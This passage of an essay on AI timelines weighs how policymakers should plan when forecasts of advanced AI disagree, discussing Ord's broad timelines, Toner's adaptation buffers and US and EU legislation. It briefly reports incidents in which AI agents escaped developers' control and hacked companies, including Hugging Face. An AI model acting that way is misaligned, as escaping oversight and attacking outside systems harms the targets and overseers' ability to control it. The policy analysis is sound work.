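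Waiting also doesn't guarantee better information. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point to the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, in which calls for more evidence delayed regulation and protected industry. They propose that the first rules should help people identify and study AI risks, and they set out 15 regulatory goals to that end. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, as evidence that governments can use before harm occurs.

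The objection about the wrong technology mostly doesn't apply to rules of this kind, since a duty to disclose test results doesn't depend on guessing which designs will succeed. Much of what Toner asked Congress for in 2024 is of this kind. The objection applies more to rules that define product categories or set technical thresholds, and the case for waiting is much stronger for those rules.

### Harms that already exist

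Some critics deny that even a near date would justify preparing. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown in AI development because of the danger to humanity. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, replied that such talk is a convenient way to avoid the harms AI already causes, whatever the executives believe. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. An objection like hers concerns whose problems get attention, so it applies equally whether the forecast is 2060 or 2035.

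Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* defends a milder version. It argues that, with limited resources, policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks, and that measures against existential risk will become necessary as AI approaches human intelligence. This is sensible for measures that governments can adopt quickly. But if a law takes five years, someone would have to recognize at least five years ahead that human-level AI is approaching, and forecasters have not been good enough at this for the plan to be safe.

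On the day Lennard's article appeared, *The Nation* published a very different one, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which called for aggressive regulation after a summer of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed one such case. These incidents fell far short of a catastrophe and don't prove that one is coming. But they show that loss of control is already causing harm, which makes it harder to treat present and future dangers as competing concerns.

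The AI Act suggests that lawmakers don't always have to choose between addressing current harms and addressing loss of control. On the same day in August 2026, the EU began requiring labels on deepfakes and enforcing both its ban on certain kinds of social scoring and the duty to address loss of control. Lennard could still reply that the public can attend to fewer issues than a law can cover.

A reader of Toner's essay used present harms to support her conclusion instead. Even if AGI is twenty years away, the reader wrote, AI already affects programming, illustration, customer service and law, and replacing just 20% of the work in such fields would put millions out of a job. The reader concluded that society should prepare now, whatever the date. Job losses on that scale hadn't happened by May 2026, when Kapoor and Narayanan reported that US unemployment was under 5% and that employment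 and wages were rising even in some occupations that had looked vulnerable. The date also matters for deciding what to prepare, because the case for an international agreement on future systems depends on it far more than the case for supporting displaced workers does.

### Who has to prove what

The commenter who cited the AAAI survey against Toner also argued that the burden of proof still lies with people who expect fast progress. The commenter wrote that an outsider should at least be uncertain which side is more credible.

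Toner's argument is compatible with that uncertainty. An outsider who trusts A and B equally would average their forecasts, and would then expect a ten-year measure to lose 15 points from a five-year delay and an immediate measure to lose 27.5. Being unsure which forecaster is right is therefore a reason to care about delay, as long as the outsider takes both seriously. A government can act on a probability, as it does when it builds flood defenses without proof of a flood. It doesn't need the burden of proof that suits a court, which has to reach a verdict.

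The commenter has a stronger point about burdensome measures. Someone who wants to stop companies from releasing their products owes the public better evidence than someone who wants to fund research. The evidence required should depend on how burdensome the measure is, which is close to the sliding standard that Kapoor and Narayanan propose. People who expect advanced AI to arrive late still need to give reasons for inaction.

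### If institutions set the pace

The date of human-level AI would also matter less if society took decades to put it to use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in safety-critical fields the spread of AI lags decades behind its invention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organizational change will do more to set the pace of AI's effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years.

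Kapoor and colleagues don't treat this as a reason to wait. They call for serious reform of institutions and say that resilience, the most neglected defense against AI risks, must become central. They would start with bottlenecks such as clinical trials, by asking whether drug testing could be made faster. Slow institutions also take longer to prepare. If organizational friction delays AI's effects by ten years but also adds ten years to the time a government needs to build a safeguard, the government has gained no time.

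Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can misuse AI without going through the slow process of adoption that a hospital or a ministry faces. Defenders may therefore need a long time to prepare for misuse while attackers need almost none, which makes the slowness of institutions a reason to start sooner.

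## Policy planning when forecasts disagree

People who agree that preparation should start now can still disagree about what to do first, because a pause in AI development next spring and a treaty in the 2030s suit different arrival dates for advanced AI. Toby Ord's Forethought essay, which builds on Toner's, responds to this problem with "broad timelines", which means spreading one's probability over a wide range of dates and planning for the whole range.

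### Ord's case for a wide range

Ord's first reason is that well-informed people from different fields give dates decades apart, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that most of the others see things less clearly. His second is that the forecasters are less sure than their reputations suggest. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal.

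Ord published his own forecast beside Kokotajlo's, as each stood earlier in 2026.

| | Ord | Kokotajlo, as Ord reports him |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific progress | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Median | 2038 | 2030 |
| 80% interval | 3 to 100 years away | 2027 to some point after 2050 |

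Ord's milestone probably comes later than Kokotajlo's, since people have to deploy AI before it can double the pace of science. The eight-year gap between their medians therefore overstates how much they disagree.

Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term. It gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. Ord thinks a smart policymaker who heard all this would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, and that "no idea" would be a better summary than "four years".

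Ord argues convincingly against planning for a single date, but his distribution and Kokotajlo's, though both broad, would justify quite different budgets. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, while Kokotajlo thought his own milestone more likely than not in that time.

### Two warnings and a hedge

Ord expects many government ministers to respond badly to this uncertainty, some by picking whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find it credible that there will be no eruption.

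Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is almost here, so those who wait for the experts to agree would have only blunt, hasty measures left. Events in autumn 2026 give this view some support. METR's report on Anthropic was unusually good evidence, yet three weeks later Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was before 2029. According to Patel, who hosted their debate, the two agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge and that civilization needs a sensible plan in either case.

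Ord urges governments, civil society and academics to hedge more against early arrival, giving it more effort than its probability alone would warrant because the world is least prepared for it. For instance, a government that saw a 20% chance of arrival within five years might spend 40% of its preparation budget on that possibility.

Ord gives different advice to people who already work on AI safety. He thinks they hedge heavily against early arrival and may even be betting on it, though he admits that it is hard to see everything the field is doing. If they are betting on it, they risk planning for conditions that will no longer exist. By 2035 the United States will be in its third presidential term from now, other companies may lead the industry, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. He therefore recommends that they put less effort into plans tailored to current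 leaders and companies and into following the daily news about who is ahead.

### How much a slow project loses

Ord also thinks these specialists underrate work that takes five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. His example is a book. He reckons that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, counting the planning, the writing, the publisher's delays and the time it takes to find readers. He used to think it was too late to start another one. But on his forecast there is only a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have expected:

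expected value = value if it is in time × probability that AI arrives later than that

A book that keeps 80% of its value needs to be only 1.25 times as good as a quick project to be the better choice. Ord says a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. He guesses that an option taking five to ten years would remain the best about half the time after this discount.

The 80% is a little generous, because some of a book's value comes after year five. Readers still tell Ord that *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, led them into the field. That kind of influence builds over a decade or more, and Ord thinks transformative AI is as likely as not to arrive within about twelve years. He also mentions that direct work is worth more today than slow work that finishes later, because AI safety gets less attention now than it probably will in the future. In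 some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing late.

Ryan Greenblatt, whose 2025 forecasts appear earlier, accepts that the distribution should be wide but still thinks most people should focus on early arrival. His probabilities are higher than Ord's, at roughly 25% for full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. On those figures the book keeps half its value, so it has to be twice as good as the quick project. He also thinks work aimed at early arrival has more leverage. Less will have changed by then, so the work is easier to target, and he considers those scenarios more dangerous, so there is more to gain by improving them.

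Greenblatt also argues that work aimed at early arrival remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. This is plausible for a method of detecting deception in AI models, from which researchers should still learn something in 2035, but much less so for a campaign directed at the people who now run a company or a ministry. Greenblatt doesn't expect short-timeline work to do much harm if AI is late, whereas Ord fears that it could use up the field's credibility.

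Michael Dickens, another of Ord's critics, doubts that even the specialists are hedging enough. He thinks they do too much research on aligning AI and too little to delay it, although alignment looks less achievable the sooner AI arrives. He also complains that people who research other problems of advanced AI almost never ask how to solve those problems if AI comes soon. The best answer he has found is a pause. Ord and Dickens may both be right, since people in a field can talk constantly about 2027 while most of them work on projects that need until 2032. Nobody in this exchange had measured what people in the field do.

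### Plans keyed to capabilities

A government can avoid part of this dispute by tying its plans to what AI systems can do. Toner proposes something close to this with her adaptation buffers in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She observes that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper. She applies her argument to biological weapons.

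1. A leading company's tests show that its newest model could help a novice make a known pathogen. Only a company with an enormous computing cluster can build such a model.
2. The cost of matching the model falls. Toner says it often takes only a couple of years before something that needed a world-class cluster runs on a gaming chip in a laptop.
3. In the meantime, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon have. They can screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and build the capacity to produce vaccines quickly.
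4. When the capability becomes widely available, an attack is harder to carry out and does less damage.

In April 2025 Toner judged that the buffer for this capability had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. She isn't a biosecurity expert and offered the defenses only as a sketch. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had proposed a similar general approach in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They urged governments to reduce the harm they expect a given capability to cause at a given level of spread, since controlling who develops AI gets harder as the number of developers grows.

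Toner prefers this to trying to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands forever. As these models require less computing power, inspectors would have to watch more and more people and would still miss some. She does support delaying open releases by months or years, which lengthens the buffer. Forecasting a dangerous capability before it appears also lengthens it.

Someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 can both support a plan like this, because a test result triggers it. But planners still need forecasts to decide when to start work on the slowest defenses, which has to begin before any such result comes in. Two years is long enough to stockpile masks but probably too short to develop a universal flu vaccine, which is also on Toner's list.

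Toner acknowledges that the approach could fail. Researchers might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. Operators of power grids and water systems might be unable to overhaul their security in time. She is pessimistic about the world's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil.

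She also doesn't apply the idea to AI systems that escape human control. A buffer protects people from the spread of a capability, but an escaped system can do damage while its developer has the only copy. As the previous section described, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without anyone first releasing or stealing the model.

### When a predicted year passes

A test result gives useful warning only if officials believe the people reporting it. Toner told Garrison Lovely, for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* in late 2025, that AI governance was improving slowly. She was fairly comfortable with that pace if the world has plenty of time to adapt, but thought it was probably too slow otherwise. She also worried about a boy-who-cried-wolf moment in which 2027 passed without AGI and people never again listened to anyone who had predicted it by then. She expected people concerned about AI safety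 to lose credibility too, even if they had never given an early date.

She thought this would be unfair to someone who had said early arrival was only 20% likely but still worth attention. Ord makes a similar point about *AI 2027*, which many news outlets reported as a firm prediction although its authors meant it as an illustration. Marcus, a critic, gives the same warning in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He adds that talk of imminent AGI has already done harm by making governments want unreliable systems and use them in war.

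Writing from within the AI safety community, Valentine (2025) proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that the community seriously reconsider its focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels much as it did in mid-2025. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, so that condition now looks unlikely to be fully met. But the danger Toner described remains, because even the shortened forecasts of Lifland and colleagues leave a good chance that 2028 will begin without AI able to automate all white-collar work.

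Giving the probability of early arrival along with the year is better than keeping quiet about it. Silence would protect the field's reputation, but it would mislead officials about a risk that many forecasters take seriously. Ord has suggested telling lay audiences that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040, a claim that would still hold if advanced AI did not arrive in 2027.

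### Which measures suit which date

Measures that help whenever advanced AI arrives are the easiest to defend, because its arrival date is so uncertain. The table sorts some of the measures discussed so far.

| When the measure pays off | Examples |
|---|---|
| Whenever advanced AI arrives | Disclosure of test results and incidents, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, disease monitoring |
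| Mainly if it arrives soon | A campaign for a pause within the year, safeguards designed for one current model, agreements that depend on the present heads of companies and governments |
| Mainly if it takes about a decade | Founding a research field, training students who will later hold senior posts, a treaty regime like the one for nuclear weapons |

Most of Toner's 2024 requests to Congress belong in the first row. That makes it a good place to start, but these measures mostly help people see a danger and would not stop a company from building a dangerous system.

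Some measures could do harm if transformative AI arrives at a different time than they were designed for. Ord's example is the restrictions the US began placing on sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. They may slow China down if transformative AI arrives in 2028. But if it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and could be ahead.

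Other measures give governments an option they can use early, late or never. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2045 could support that request without giving up much, although it would not satisfy someone who wants a pause by summer.

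The draft SAFE AI Act, which members of Congress released in December 2026, combines quick and slow measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of three serious proposals. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet safety standards. It would also let a federal testing center limit how fast capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

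Even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028. That is fast compared with the EU's AI Act. Under Ord's forecast, the delay would matter little, since he gives transformative AI only a 10% chance of arriving within three years. Lifland's group expects AI to outperform the best human research teams during 2027. If they are right, most of the draft would probably take effect too late, and the emergency power would matter most. Including both the delayed provisions and the emergency power is a sensible hedge, provided the Commerce Department has the staff to recognize an emergency before the evaluators are in place.

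The executive branch can sometimes move faster. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### Planning for the next 6 to 12 months

After METR's report, some people in AI safety concluded that even 18 months was too long to wait. Nikola Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. He reasons that in many of the scenarios where the leading company fails to align its systems, only a pause or a sharp slowdown in the next 6 to 12 months would prevent a catastrophe. In his view, most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on things unlikely to pay off that soon. He advises them to switch to one of these:

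- persuading the AI companies to slow down or pause without government involvement;
- lobbying California for a law or executive order that would make them do so;
- lobbying the federal government, if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face hack occurs in the next six months.

He would prefer that technical people outside the companies gather evidence of risk and build the means to verify a pause. He still wants some researchers to work on alignment in case superintelligence arrives anyway.

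In September 2026, state legislators from New York, Illinois and California wrote to leading AI developers, urging them to act immediately because AI was likely to advance faster than governments were moving (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They insisted that company action was no substitute for government action.

If Jurkovic's forecast is right, Ord's arithmetic changes a lot. Suppose the forecast implies an 80% chance that AI arrives within five years. A book that takes five years to write would then keep only 20% of its expected value, and would have to be five times as good as a quick project to match it. Ord says the best option is often several times better than the next, so a few slow projects would still be worthwhile, but far fewer than he supposed.

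Jurkovic's changing forecasts are a reason not to move everyone at once. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* he originally expected AGI in 2027. In February 2026 he moved his median to the end of 2029, because AI had advanced less than he predicted, and in November he returned it to about the end of 2027. He was right to respond to the evidence each time. But a research group that reorganized around his median would have changed plans twice in nine months, and students can't start and abandon a PhD that quickly.

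His forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, but he is campaigning for a slowdown. If he succeeds, AI will arrive later and the slow projects will regain much of their value. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He would pause first to gain time and then negotiate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Under Lifland's plan, governments would need experienced negotiators, ways to check compliance and a mature science of alignment, all of which take years to build.

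If the forecasts are right and nobody slows down, most slow projects will be too late. Quick ones may not be enough either, since Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company built it in 2027.

The newer forecasts therefore strengthen Ord's advice to governments, which he already thought were doing too little about early arrival. They weaken his advice to specialists, more of whom should now be working on things that could matter within a year. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if the crucial events come later. Jurkovic's campaigns meet the first requirement, but a fallback still needs people who are working toward the 2030s.
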